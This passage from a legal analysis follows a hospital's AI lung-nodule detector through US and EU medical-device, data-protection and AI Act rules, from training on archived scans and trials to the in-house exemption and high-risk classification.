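Without a predicate, the company could ask for De Novo classification, unless the detector's risk put it in Class III. A company that expects to need premarket approval has to plan a live test that can show safety and effectiveness without relying on an older product.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised, most of them through 510(k)s, and reports that several types of AI radiology device had been under consideration for exemption from the 510(k) requirement. If the FDA exempted the detector's type, the company could skip the 510(k) but would still have to register, follow the quality rules and report adverse events. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI,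 and in August it asked for public comments on how to assess such devices (FDA, 2026).

### The detector in both systems

| Stage | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 40,000 archived scans | Outside Part 812 until the software has a defined medical use, though a board may need to review it | Not a clinical investigation, and outside the AI Act |
| Silent trial on 3,000 patients | Probably an exempt diagnostic study, with board review | Unclear under both the MDR and the AI Act |
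| Live test on 500 patients | Exempt or nonsignificant risk in most designs | Clinical investigation, normally with an application to the national authority |
| Sale inside a scanner | Clearance, De Novo classification or approval first | Conformity assessment and CE mark first |

The silent trial shows the advantage of the American approach. The patients may well count as subjects, but the hospital can know roughly what to do without settling that question. The trial fits the exemption because nobody uses the output for diagnosis, and the board protects the patients' interests. In Europe, the same trial could require anything from an ethics review to informed consent from all 3,000 patients, depending on how authorities interpret two laws.

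For the live test, the United States relies more on local judgement than the European Union does. A review board can allow a nonsignificant-risk study without an application to any government body. In the European Union, the hospital would have to apply to the national authority even for a Class IIa detector, although it could usually start once the authority had validated the application. The European approach is slower, but it gives an outside body a chance to notice if a hospital has misjudged its own software.

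American sponsors can also correct a device faster. In an FDA-approved study, a sponsor may make a developmental change in response to what it has learned and notify the agency within five working days, as long as the change does not significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation. A fix for scans that fail to load would qualify. Retraining the model on the first 200 patients is much harder to defend as a minor change. In the European Union, the hospital would generally wait at least 38 days after notifying the authority.

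European law is stricter about free supply, since a hospital that regularly gives its detector away may be placing it on the EU market. The American definition of commercial distribution refers to devices "held or offered for sale", which fits free software less well. Relying on that wording would be risky for the hospital, because in its letters to Exer and SeniorLife the FDA cited the lack of an approved application as a separate violation from the failure to notify the agency before commercial distribution.

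If the hospital is in Europe, its results can still be useful to a scanner manufacturer that wants to sell in the United States. Under section 812.28, the FDA accepts data from a well-designed foreign investigation that followed good clinical practice, including ethics committee review and documented informed consent. The live test should qualify. A silent trial without consent might not, although the FDA can waive the requirement, or accept the data if it finds them credible and the study adequately protected the patients. The manufacturer should ask the FDA about this before the trial begins, while the hospital can still change the protocol.

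## What the law requires while the tool is still being built

Data law applies while the hospital trains its detector on the 40,000 archived scans. Product law matters later, because whoever releases the detector will have to show how the hospital built it. Some of that evidence will exist only if someone records it during development.

### Using patients' scans under the GDPR

To train the tool on the scans, the hospital needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent or a task in the public interest, as it would for any use of personal data. It must also meet one of the exceptions in Article 9, because the scans are health data, which that article generally bars organisations from processing.

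The GDPR makes it easier to reuse patient data for research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Under its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft, reuse for scientific research counts as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. The hospital can often keep its existing legal basis. For the Article 9 exception, it needs either the patients' explicit consent or an EU or national law that authorises the research, with safeguards.

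Consent would be hard to obtain for an old archive because many patients will have moved. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't, which would make the training data less representative. A hospital in a country with a suitable research law will normally prefer to rely on that law instead of consent. Member states can add their own conditions for health data, so a project with hospitals in three countries may have to satisfy three sets of rules.

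All this depends on the work being scientific research. The EDPB looks for a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable results that the researchers share, qualified and independent researchers, an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. A project with all six features can be presumed to qualify. If some are missing, the researchers have to justify why it should count as research. The GDPR's concept of research is wider than the AI Act's scientific-use exemption because it allows a commercial aim, while the exemption requires research to be the sole purpose. The hospital can therefore plan to license its detector and still be doing research. Its case would be much weaker if its engineers were only tuning the model to a manufacturer's specification, with no research plan and no intention of publishing.

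National law decides whether an ethics committee must review a study on stored scans, but a review is worth having even when it is optional, as evidence that the study meets ethical standards. The hospital must assess the risks to patients before it starts, since the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for large-scale use of health data. It must also tell patients about the new use of their scans. The GDPR waives this duty when telling them would take disproportionate effort, but only for data that came from someone other than the patient, so the hospital probably cannot rely on this exception for its own scans.

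### When scans and models count as anonymous

The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but deleting the names from scans may not be enough to make them anonymous. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a consultation draft, the likelihood of identifying anyone must be insignificant, though it need not be zero. Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. If the hospital sends scans without names to an institute that decides for itself how to use them, the scans may be anonymous for the institute while remaining personal data for the hospital. If the institute works on the hospital's instructions, anonymity is judged from the hospital's perspective for both.

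The EDPB proposes three tests: whether someone could isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person. If none of these is possible, the data counts as anonymous. If any is possible, further analysis is needed. CT scans are hard to anonymise because detailed records of individuals are generally easier to re-identify than aggregated figures. A chest scan shows old fractures, implants and the shape of the ribs, which someone with another scan of the same patient might be able to match. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but only alongside technical measures. If a few patients remain identifiable, the hospital has to treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles those patients' records separately.

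Even if the scans are anonymous for the recipient, the hospital may have to tell patients who receives them. The Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* in 2025 that this duty depends on whether the data were personal for the organisation that collected them. The Commission has since proposed a reform that includes its own reading of the judgment, but the Council rejected that approach in February 2026, as Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) reports in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*.

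A trained model can contain personal data too. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data used to train it is insignificant, whether by extracting it directly from the model or through queries. The detector outputs marks rather than images, so queries are unlikely to reveal much. Someone who has the model's weights can try other ways to extract the data, so the hospital should test whether they work and keep the results.

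Whether the model's weights still contain personal data matters when the scanner manufacturer licenses the model. If they do, the manufacturer should check that the hospital trained the model lawfully, looking at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of later use under the GDPR. The hospital would still be responsible for the original breach.

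### Scans from other hospitals: the European Health Data Space

The hospital will probably want scans from elsewhere, at least to test the detector. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation, will let developers apply to a national health data access body for them. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* lists training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices, among the permitted purposes. This work must be part of health research meant to benefit patients, health professionals or others who use the results. Both companies and public bodies can apply.

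This route is not open yet. The regulation applies in general from 26 March 2027, but most of the rules on secondary use, meaning use for purposes other than the patient's own care, start on 26 March 2029. Some categories, such as genomic data, follow on 26 March 2031. In the timetable in the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, the 2031 date for medical images is for exchanging them between those who treat a patient. Scans in electronic health records should be available for training from 2029, except where patients have opted out.

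Permit holders will have to work inside a secure computing environment from which they cannot download personal data. They will get pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the patient's identity, only if anonymised data are not enough. They must publish their results within 18 months, and the results may contain only anonymous data. If a model's weights count as a result, the developer may have to show that the model is anonymous before taking it out of the secure environment.

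As a data holder, the hospital will have to describe its datasets for a public catalogue, check the description every year and normally supply requested data within three months. If another developer's software finds a probable cancer in one of the hospital's old scans, that developer must tell the access body, which passes the finding to the hospital. The hospital then informs the patient or the patient's doctor as national law provides.

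### American privacy and research rules

The HIPAA Privacy Rule gives a hospital in the United States four main ways to use the scans for research:

- Each patient signs an authorisation.
- A review board or privacy board waives authorisation because the privacy risk is minimal and the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and the identifiable data.
- The hospital removes names, record numbers and other direct identifiers but keeps details such as dates and towns. The recipient of this "limited data set" signs an agreement on its use.
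- The hospital de-identifies the scans. Either an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small, or the hospital removes 18 listed types of identifier and has no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone.

The list of 18 identifiers makes American law more predictable than the EDPB's approach, but a dataset that satisfies it may still be personal data in Europe. To satisfy the list, a developer must also remove exact dates and most locations smaller than a state, which may later be needed to show where the patients came from. A limited data set can be the better choice for that reason.

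The Common Rule applies to human-subjects research that the government conducts or supports. It exempts many studies of existing records, including those where researchers record the information in a form that doesn't readily identify patients. For other minimal-risk studies, a review board can waive consent if the research would otherwise be impracticable. Once the software counts as a device, the FDA's separate rules on review boards may apply even if the study has an exemption or a HIPAA waiver.

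### Using sensitive data to find bias

The hospital doesn't need special permission to use data on sex to check whether its detector misses more nodules in women than in men. Data on ethnicity, however, have the same special protection as health data. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added in July 2026, provides a legal basis for using such specially protected data to detect and correct bias.

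Article 4a replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. Deployers and providers of other AI systems and models can now use it too, if the suspected bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. These added groups may check for bias but are not required to. Everyone who relies on the Article must pseudonymise the data, restrict and document access, and record why no other data would do. The Article is in Chapter I of the Act, which already applies, so providers can use it before the high-risk requirements start to apply in August 2028.

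However, the Act does not apply to development before release, and a developer that relies on this exclusion may find it hard to claim a legal basis from the same Act. Recital 9 of the amending regulation suggests that legislators did not intend this result, because it describes Article 4a as a way for providers to prepare for the high-risk requirements. The hospital would be safer if it also had a basis in national research law.

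The conditions on sharing and deletion may also make it impossible to repeat the test, so the hospital should keep a detailed report of the method and the anonymous results.

### How product law reaches back

Article 10 of the AI Act governs how a provider develops a high-risk system as well as how the finished system performs. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, the provider must develop the system using data that meet quality criteria. Its data practices must cover where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, how the data are labelled and cleaned, the assumptions behind them, and any gaps or possible biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the geographical and clinical setting where people will use the system.

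If someone has lawfully released a detector by August 2028, further copies of the same type and model can remain exempt from these criteria until the design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The MDR has no such delay. Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management, verification and validation. Annex II requires documentation that makes the design stages understandable. MDCG expects the data to represent the intended patients in age, sex, ethnicity, location, medical condition and similar characteristics. Manufacturers can keep one set of documentation for both laws.

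In the United States, the FDA's quality system rule has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. For Class II and III devices, and for Class I devices automated with software, manufacturers must plan the design, define its requirements, review it, test it and control changes. They must also record the date and participants of each design review. The FDA has long accepted that these controls do not cover early concepts or feasibility studies, but they apply once a manufacturer decides to develop a design.

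A research group does not need a full quality system for every experiment. Formal design reviews would be wasted on a model that may be dropped within a month. But saving a list of files or copying the scanner's name from an image takes almost no effort, and the hospital should do both from the first day.

| Record | Can the hospital reconstruct it later? |
|---|---|
| Legal basis, ethics decisions and privacy waivers | Copies, perhaps, but nobody can backdate an approval |
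| Scanner make, model and settings for each scan | Yes, if a link to the original scan survives |
| Coded patient identity, age, sex and source hospital | Yes, on the same condition |
| Rules for including and excluding scans | Only if the code or protocol survives |
| Who labelled each nodule, under what instructions, and where they disagreed | No, but new readers can label the scans again |
| Which scans were for training, tuning and testing | Only from saved lists, or from the original code, file order and random seed |
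| Every occasion on which the team looked at test results | No |
| Code version, settings and weights for each training run | Partly, and retraining may produce a different model |
| Risks considered, design choices and the reasons for them | No, because a later account is not a record made at the time |
| Results of bias tests on data since deleted | No |

The hospital can keep coded references to the scans in the product file instead of copies, with the key stored separately under strict access controls. Under the MDR, the manufacturer must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after the last device reaches the market, so the hospital should reach an early agreement on who will hold the key.

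### What goes wrong with the 40,000 scans

Suppose the hospital never recorded which scanner took each image. Its test set includes 1,000 scans with nodules, 900 from its main scanner and 100 from an older machine of another make. The detector finds the nodules in 846 of the 900 and 60 of the 100. Its overall success rate of 90.6% looks good, but it misses the nodules in 40% of the scans from the older machine. If the company licensing the model makes that type of machine, the detector works badly on the company's own product, and no one could tell this from the hospital's results.

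The detector may also have learned to recognise a scanner instead of a nodule. If the hospital sends most patients with suspected cancer to one machine, the model can score better by treating that machine's image texture as a sign of disease. The developers of the kidney model that failed its silent trial were able to trace part of the problem to the image format only because they could compare the formats.

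Scan files normally record the scanner's make and model in a header. The hospital can recover this information if it can still match its training copies to the originals, but not if it stripped the headers and destroyed the key to make the data anonymous. Anonymising the data helps with privacy law but makes product law harder to meet, so pseudonymised data are often the better compromise while development continues.

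**Patient origin** is harder to determine from an image. Tuberculosis and some fungal infections leave harmless scars that can look like nodules, and these infections are much more common in some regions than others. A detector trained where the scars are rare may produce many false marks where they are common. A university hospital also receives referrals from smaller hospitals, so its patients may be sicker than those of the manufacturer's customers. If the hospital doesn't know where its patients came from, the manufacturer can't show that the data suit the places where it wants to sell. The manufacturer could partly fix this by adding scans from other hospitals, because Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to meet the criteria.

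Losing the **split between training and test data** does the most damage. MDCG points to the AI Act's definition of testing data as data for an independent evaluation, and without the split nobody can show that the evaluation was independent. Patients with nodules often return for follow-up scans, so the 40,000 scans come from fewer than 40,000 people. Suppose the hospital randomly assigned 80% of the scans to training and 20% to testing, without keeping each patient's scans together. For a test scan from a patient with three scans, the chance that both others also landed in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In the other 96% of cases, the model would have trained on at least one scan of the same chest, perhaps with the same nodule, so the test would partly measure memorization.

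The hospital cannot fix this by drawing a new split for the existing model, because that model may have trained on any of the archived scans. It could use the 3,000 scans from the silent trial as a new test set if it uses the patient key to exclude patients who also appear in the archive, and shows that nobody used the trial's results to adjust the model. Otherwise, it could retrain with a properly recorded split, but the silent trial and the live test on 500 patients would not have tested the new model.

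## Tools that a hospital builds and uses itself

When the live test is over and the radiologists start using the detector on every chest CT, the hospital has put it into service under both the EU's MDR and its AI Act. The detector would normally need a CE mark and, if it is in Class IIa or above, review by a notified body. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets an EU health institution make and use its own device without either if it meets certain conditions, though the safety and performance requirements in Annex I still apply. American law has no such provision, so a hospital there has to rely on less certain arguments.

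### The conditions of the European exemption

A health institution is an organisation whose main purpose is to treat patients or promote public health. According to MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), this includes hospitals and the laboratories that support them, but not gyms or spas. Making a device includes modifying an existing one, or giving a new medical purpose to a CE-marked product or to software meant only for research. A hospital that downloads a university's experimental nodule detector and uses it for patient care therefore has the same duties as if it had written the code.

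The hospital must not transfer the device to **another legal entity**. Several hospitals in different towns can be one entity if they share an organiser and a quality system, and a single hospital can house several entities. The detector could therefore lawfully run at a branch 100 km away, but not in a ground-floor imaging clinic owned by a separate company. National authorities may clarify how the term applies in their own health system. Staff may use in-house software remotely, but an app that patients use outside the institution does not qualify as in-house software.

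MDCG guidance lets institutions exchange specimens and results, provided that the results are read at the institution that made the device. By analogy, a neighbouring hospital could send a scan to the hospital that built the detector and get back a report. A regular paid service would be riskier, because it could come under the MDR's rule on commercial diagnosis at a distance. Authorities could then ask for the EU declaration of conformity, which an in-house device does not have.

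The hardest condition for the detector to satisfy is that **no equivalent device on the market** can meet the needs of the target patient group at the appropriate level of performance. Several companies already sell CE-marked lung-nodule software in Europe, so the hospital has to explain in its documentation why none of these products is adequate. Saving the licence fee is not a sufficient reason, because MDCG excludes devices made purely for economic motives.

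Suppose many of the hospital's patients have tuberculosis scars. The hospital runs a commercial product and its own detector on the 3,000 scans from the silent trial. Both find 92% of the nodules, but the commercial product makes 2,400 false marks, mostly on scars, against 900 for the hospital's detector. This would be a respectable justification. It would be weaker if the hospital could say only that its detector worked better on "our patients", because MDCG defines a target group by a shared disease, condition or characteristic. Most models do well at the hospital that trained them, so almost any hospital could claim the exemption if that were enough.

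The hospital should search the market before it first makes the device, which for software presumably means well before the radiologists start using it. Only products that it can obtain in its own country count. It must keep searching after the device is made. If an equivalent CE-marked product appears later, the original justification remains valid for the period before that. However, MDCG expects the hospital to start switching to that product if it is at least as good and meets the patients' needs.

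The hospital must make and use the detector under an appropriate **quality management system**, which need not cover the whole hospital. MDCG suggests using the MDR's list for commercial manufacturers as a guide to what the system should cover. The system should include risk management throughout the device's life and a way to find out about new CE-marked competitors. The hospital must also document the detector's design, purpose and performance in enough detail for an authority to check it against Annex I. Once the detector is in routine use, the hospital must review its performance and correct any faults. National law determines whether the hospital must also report incidents to the authorities.

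The hospital must publish a declaration that names the hospital, identifies the device and states that the device meets the requirements of Annex I, or explains which ones it does not fully meet and why. MDCG's template also includes the risk class and intended purpose. Patients and journalists can learn from the declaration that the device exists, but the hospital writes it and no authority has to check it.

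Finally, the exemption does not cover manufacture on an **industrial scale**, which the MDR leaves undefined. MDCG considers the volume of production, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process, and says that an institution should not make more devices than it expects to need. These factors suit test reagents better than software, since a second copy of a program costs almost nothing. MDCG accepts that analysing many specimens does not in itself make a laboratory test industrial. A detector that reads 50,000 scans a year for one hospital should therefore not count as industrial manufacture, but a hospital that builds a system for producing and supporting hundreds of installations would find it harder to show that it is within the limit.

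A hospital that meets every condition should still check its national rules, because member states can restrict particular types of in-house device and inspect the institutions that make them. Some may also require the hospital to notify the authority.

### Whether in-house AI is high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to AI in a regulated product only if product law requires a third party to assess that product. In its 2025 guidance on the Act, MDCG reasons that no notified body assesses an in-house device, so such a device is not high-risk. Oddly, this means that a hospital is using a high-risk system if it buys a nodule detector, but not if it builds an identical one.

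Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a product as high-risk even if the manufacturer takes that option, because the law still subjects the product to enhanced scrutiny before release. One could argue that a Class IIa detector is likewise high-risk when a hospital builds it for its own use, because the hospital has merely chosen a lighter route for a product that is subject to such scrutiny.

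The comparison is imperfect. In the Commission's examples, such as toys and machinery, the manufacturer still has to complete a conformity assessment, and the Commission treats the mandatory standards as equivalent to a third party's check. Article 5(5) removes the conformity assessment without requiring such standards instead. MDCG's argument is therefore stronger on the wording of the rule, but it is less convincing on the rule's purpose, because a missed cancer harms the patient just as much when the hospital built the tool itself.

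MDCG seems to have had similar doubts. It referred to the "inherent possible risks" of in-house AI and promised further guidance with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board on appropriate requirements. No such guidance appears to have come out by early December 2026, and the Commission's draft on product-related AI does not mention in-house devices.

The hospital can rely on MDCG's answer only while it meets the conditions of Article 5(5). If it never had a good reason to reject the commercial nodule detectors, its own detector should have gone to a notified body and will be high-risk once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply in August 2028.

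A tool can also become high-risk through Annex III of the Act, which does not depend on notified bodies. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that this annex covers emergency patient triage, and that the Commission's draft applies both routes at once to triage tools that are medical devices. If the hospital adapted its detector to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, the detector could be high-risk from December 2027 rather than August 2028, even as an in-house device.

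Some duties apply whatever the risk category. The Act's bans on certain AI practices cover in-house tools, as do its transparency rules, which apply, for instance, when a patient talks to a chatbot. In 2025, MDCG also listed a duty to ensure that staff have enough AI literacy, but the Act has since changed, so the hospital should check the current text. These duties are not very demanding for software that marks scans, such as the detector, which will need much more work to meet the requirements of the MDR's Annex I and the GDPR.

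### The proposal to relax the exemption

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would change the in-house rules as part of a wider reform of device law. It would also change how the AI Act covers medical devices in general.

| | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Not to any other legal entity | Allowed to another health institution if public health, patient safety or patient health justifies it, or for a public health emergency |
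| An equivalent device appears | Hospital should start moving to it, according to MDCG | Hospital may continue for up to 10 years after it becomes aware |
| Documentation | Must explain the manufacturing facility, process, design, performance and purpose | Must be detailed enough to check compliance with Annex I |
| National powers | Authorities may request further information, restrict types of device and inspect | Restriction and inspection remain, but the general power to require further information goes |
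| In-house laboratory tests under the IVDR | Must justify the lack of an equivalent | Justification no longer needed |

A hospital that receives a transferred device would have to report incidents to the hospital that made it, and both would have to keep the device traceable. The university hospital could then share its detector with a children's hospital that has no suitable alternative, but not with a scanner company, which is not a health institution.

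The European Commission argues that in-house devices are essential where the market does not meet patients' needs, and that some of the paperwork for them is unnecessary. It also wants to encourage clinical research on these devices and give hospitals more certainty when a competing commercial product appears. A hospital that scrapped its own tool as soon as it could buy one would be vulnerable if the supplier later raised the price or withdrew the product.

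Industry supports simpler rules for hospitals but wants CE-marked devices to remain the default. *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026), a position paper from the trade association MedTech Europe, warns of a "two-tier" system in which companies pay for a full conformity assessment while hospitals use similar products without one. It argues this would weaken the incentive to develop certified devices, and asks legislators to restore the condition on equivalent laboratory tests.

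The association's argument is strongest for common tools such as nodule detectors, where several companies have already paid for certification, and weaker for rare diseases, where there may be no company that wants to sell a product. MedTech Europe also cites surveys in which half of clinicians reported problems with device availability since the MDR took effect, and half of hospital pharmacists said shortages made it harder to give the best care. It uses these figures to argue for faster certification, but they are also a good reason to let hospitals make their own devices.

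The 10-year period looks too long for AI software. By the end of it, the hospital would probably have replaced its scanners, and competitors would have released several generations of better models. The period also begins only when the hospital becomes aware of an equivalent, which gives the hospital a reason not to search thoroughly for one.

The proposal is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's text, with some changes. On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a final text. Until they do, hospitals must meet the existing conditions.

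### Hospital-written software in the United States

The detector is a device under American law no matter who writes it, but a hospital's duties are uncertain if it never sells the software. The duty to submit a 510(k) applies to those who must register with the FDA and who propose to begin commercial distribution. A hospital that only uses its software internally is not clearly distributing it commercially.

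Federal rules also exempt licensed practitioners from registration if they make devices solely for use in their own practice. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) applies this exemption to a doctor who writes an app for patients. The doctor does not become a manufacturer by letting colleagues in the same group practice use the app, but would by promoting it for general use by other doctors.

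The exemption refers to practitioners. A university hospital could argue that it is a very large group practice, but the people who built the detector are probably data scientists. Software that is exempt from registration is also still a device, so the FDA could object if it were unsafe or lacked a required approval. A hospital that relies on the exemption mostly depends on the FDA's lack of interest in tools that stay in-house.

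Hospitals sometimes argue that their software is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protects a practitioner's right to use a "legally marketed device" for any condition. A radiologist may therefore use a cleared detector on a type of patient that its label does not mention. The section does not cover an uncleared detector, because such a detector is not legally marketed.

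The broader argument is strongest for software that automates a written protocol. Few people would call a scoring chart that a hospital printed for its doctors a medical device, and it seems strange that doing the same sums on a screen should change that. The detector is different because it finds patterns in images that no protocol describes. Installing it for every radiologist is more like supplying equipment than making a decision about a patient.

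### What the laboratory-test ruling changes

Laboratories that design and perform their own tests were in a similar position for decades. The FDA maintained that these laboratory-developed tests were devices but generally did not enforce the device rules against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end that policy over four years. A federal district court in Texas struck down the rule on 31 March 2025 in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. The FDA did not appeal and restored the earlier wording of its regulation that September.

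The court held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service and that the statutory definition of a device covers physical products. It also relied on Congress's decision to regulate laboratory services under a separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA).

A hospital might have difficulty extending the ruling to its nodule detector by arguing that the detector is part of the professional service its radiologists provide. No equivalent of CLIA covers hospital algorithms, so one of the court's main reasons doesn't apply. The ruling also leaves the FDA free to regulate the instruments and test kits that laboratories use, and a nodule detector is more like those than like a radiologist's reading.

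The court's emphasis on physical products is more helpful to the hospital, since taken literally it would exclude all software from the definition of a device. That reading is hard to defend, because in 2016 Congress removed certain software functions from the definition, which would have been pointless if software could never be a device. The decision also does not bind other courts.

The ruling shows that a court may refuse to defer to the FDA's view of its own powers, as the Supreme Court had told judges to do the year before. If the FDA issued a rule on hospital-written software, it could expect a similar challenge. The ruling is most useful to a hospital laboratory that uses its own algorithm to interpret its tests, because that software is much harder to separate from the laboratory's service.

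### How often hospitals check their models

If the FDA does not review a hospital's software, patients depend on the hospital to test it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% had done so for bias.

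Most of the hospitals that used models got them from their electronic health record supplier. Those that built their own were more likely to evaluate them locally. Building a model may give a hospital the staff and data to test it, or perhaps only well-resourced hospitals build or test models. Hospitals with higher operating margins also evaluated more often, which fits the second explanation.

The figures are three years old, and practice may have improved since. Hospitals also reported the figures themselves, so one that ran a quick comparison could give the same answer as one that ran a silent trial on 3,000 patients. Even so, a large minority did not report making even a basic local check. European hospitals that use the in-house exemption are legally required to review their experience with a device, but this does not guarantee that they do it well.

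### The act that ends the exemption

In the running example, the European exemption ends when the hospital transfers the detector to the scanner manufacturer. Delivering a working copy is clearly a transfer. Signing a licence for finished software may already count as placing it on the market, so before signing, the hospital should settle who will obtain the CE mark.

The hospital might instead supply only the weights and leave the manufacturer to build a product around them. It could then argue that it had transferred only a component and that its own detector had stayed in the hospital. This argument is reasonable but may not hold for long. Once the manufacturer's version has a CE mark, the hospital has to explain why it still needs its own detector when a product based on the same model is on the market. It might be able to justify keeping its own if the commercial version works only inside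 a scanner that the hospital doesn't own. Otherwise, under MDCG's guidance, it should start moving to the commercial product.

In the United States, the hospital's regulatory position changes as soon as it offers to sell the detector, because it can no longer say that the software is solely for its own practice.

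## How incorporation into a medical device changes the tool's legal status

The scanner manufacturer licenses the hospital's model and builds the nodule detector into a CT scanner, which is itself a medical device. In the European Union, AI inside a medical device can be a device in its own right, a safety component of the larger device, or a part with no safety role. A device or safety component will usually have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products from 2 August 2028. Those requirements do not apply to a part with no safety role.

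Suppose the new scanner has three AI functions. A nodule alert, based on the hospital's model, marks suspected nodules for the radiologist. Dose control sets the amount of X-ray radiation for each patient. Appointment sorting arranges the day's bookings so that the scanner is rarely idle. Each function has to be classified separately, even though the customer buys all three in one machine.

### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

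Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The AI system is itself a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, which include the MDR and the IVDR, or its provider intends it to be a safety component of such a product.
2. That law requires a third party to assess the product. For medical devices, the third party is a notified body.

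The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat an AI system as a product in its own right if someone places it on the market independently, it has its own intended purpose, and one of the listed laws regulates it directly. This can be true even when the system is embedded in another product. A safety component is part of a regulated product, and the safety assessment of the whole product should cover it even if the company also sells it separately.

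According to the draft, an AI tool that meets both conditions can be high-risk whether it is supplied as an add-on, a software update or a remote service. For example, the manufacturer might sell the scanner without the nodule alert and offer the alert a year later as a paid update, or run the alert on its own servers and send the marks back to the hospital.

The draft explains Article 6(1) with examples such as lifts, toys and gas appliances, but has no worked example from medicine. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists AI in robot-assisted surgery as a safety component. This is helpful, but it is an easy case. The manufacturer of a scanner has to reason by analogy.

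The draft guidelines may also change. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gave 23 July as the deadline for comments, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reported that the Commission would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The final guidelines will not bind the Court of Justice, though national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

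### Rule 11 and the device's class

The second condition depends on the device's risk class. For most medical software, the class comes from Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa.
- It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
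- Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in Class I.

The nodule alert provides information for diagnosis, so it is at least Class IIa. A literal reading of Rule 11 could put it in Class III, because a missed lung cancer can kill. Under MDCG's software guidance, the class also depends on how much the decision relies on the software, which can lead to a lower class. An alert that marks nodules for a radiologist who still reads the whole scan could reasonably be in Class IIb. The case for Class III would be much stronger if the alert determined which scans no radiologist needed to open.

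Whether a product is in Class IIa or Class III affects how closely the notified body examines it under device law, but makes no difference under Article 6(1), because all classes from IIa upwards need a notified body.

Under Annex VIII, software that drives a device or influences its use is in the same class as that device. A CT scanner is in Class IIb because it emits ionising radiation for diagnosis, so its dose-control software is also in Class IIb.

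In its 2025 guidance on the AI Act, MDCG sets out how the device classes correspond to high-risk status:

| Type of device | Notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR Class I, except the types in the next row | No | No |
| MDR Class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| Products without a medical purpose in Annex XVI of the MDR, such as some cosmetic lasers | Yes, except non-invasive products in Class I | Yes, with the same exception |
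| IVDR Class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR Class A, sterile, and Classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| In-house devices that meet Article 5(5) | No | No |

AI in a Class IIb scanner is not always high-risk. This table covers only AI with a medical purpose, and the first condition still applies. A scanner can need a notified body and still contain AI that is neither a device nor a safety component.

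The result in the second row is also odd, because the notified body checks only the sterility aspects of a sterile Class I device, yet MDCG considers this enough to make the AI in it high-risk. A manufacturer should therefore find out why a Class I device is in that class, and whether it has a measuring function, before assuming that the high-risk rules don't apply.

A device's class helps determine whether its AI is high-risk, but high-risk status does not move the device into a higher class. A Class IIa nodule alert, for example, stays in Class IIa after August 2028.

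### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The original AI Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. It did not define "safety function". Manufacturers worried that almost any AI in a regulated product might count as a safety component, since nearly everything in a scanner, for example, has some connection with safety.

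The European Union kept both parts of the definition in Article 3(14) but added an explanation. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property. The provider determines that purpose, and a component does not fulfil a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product.

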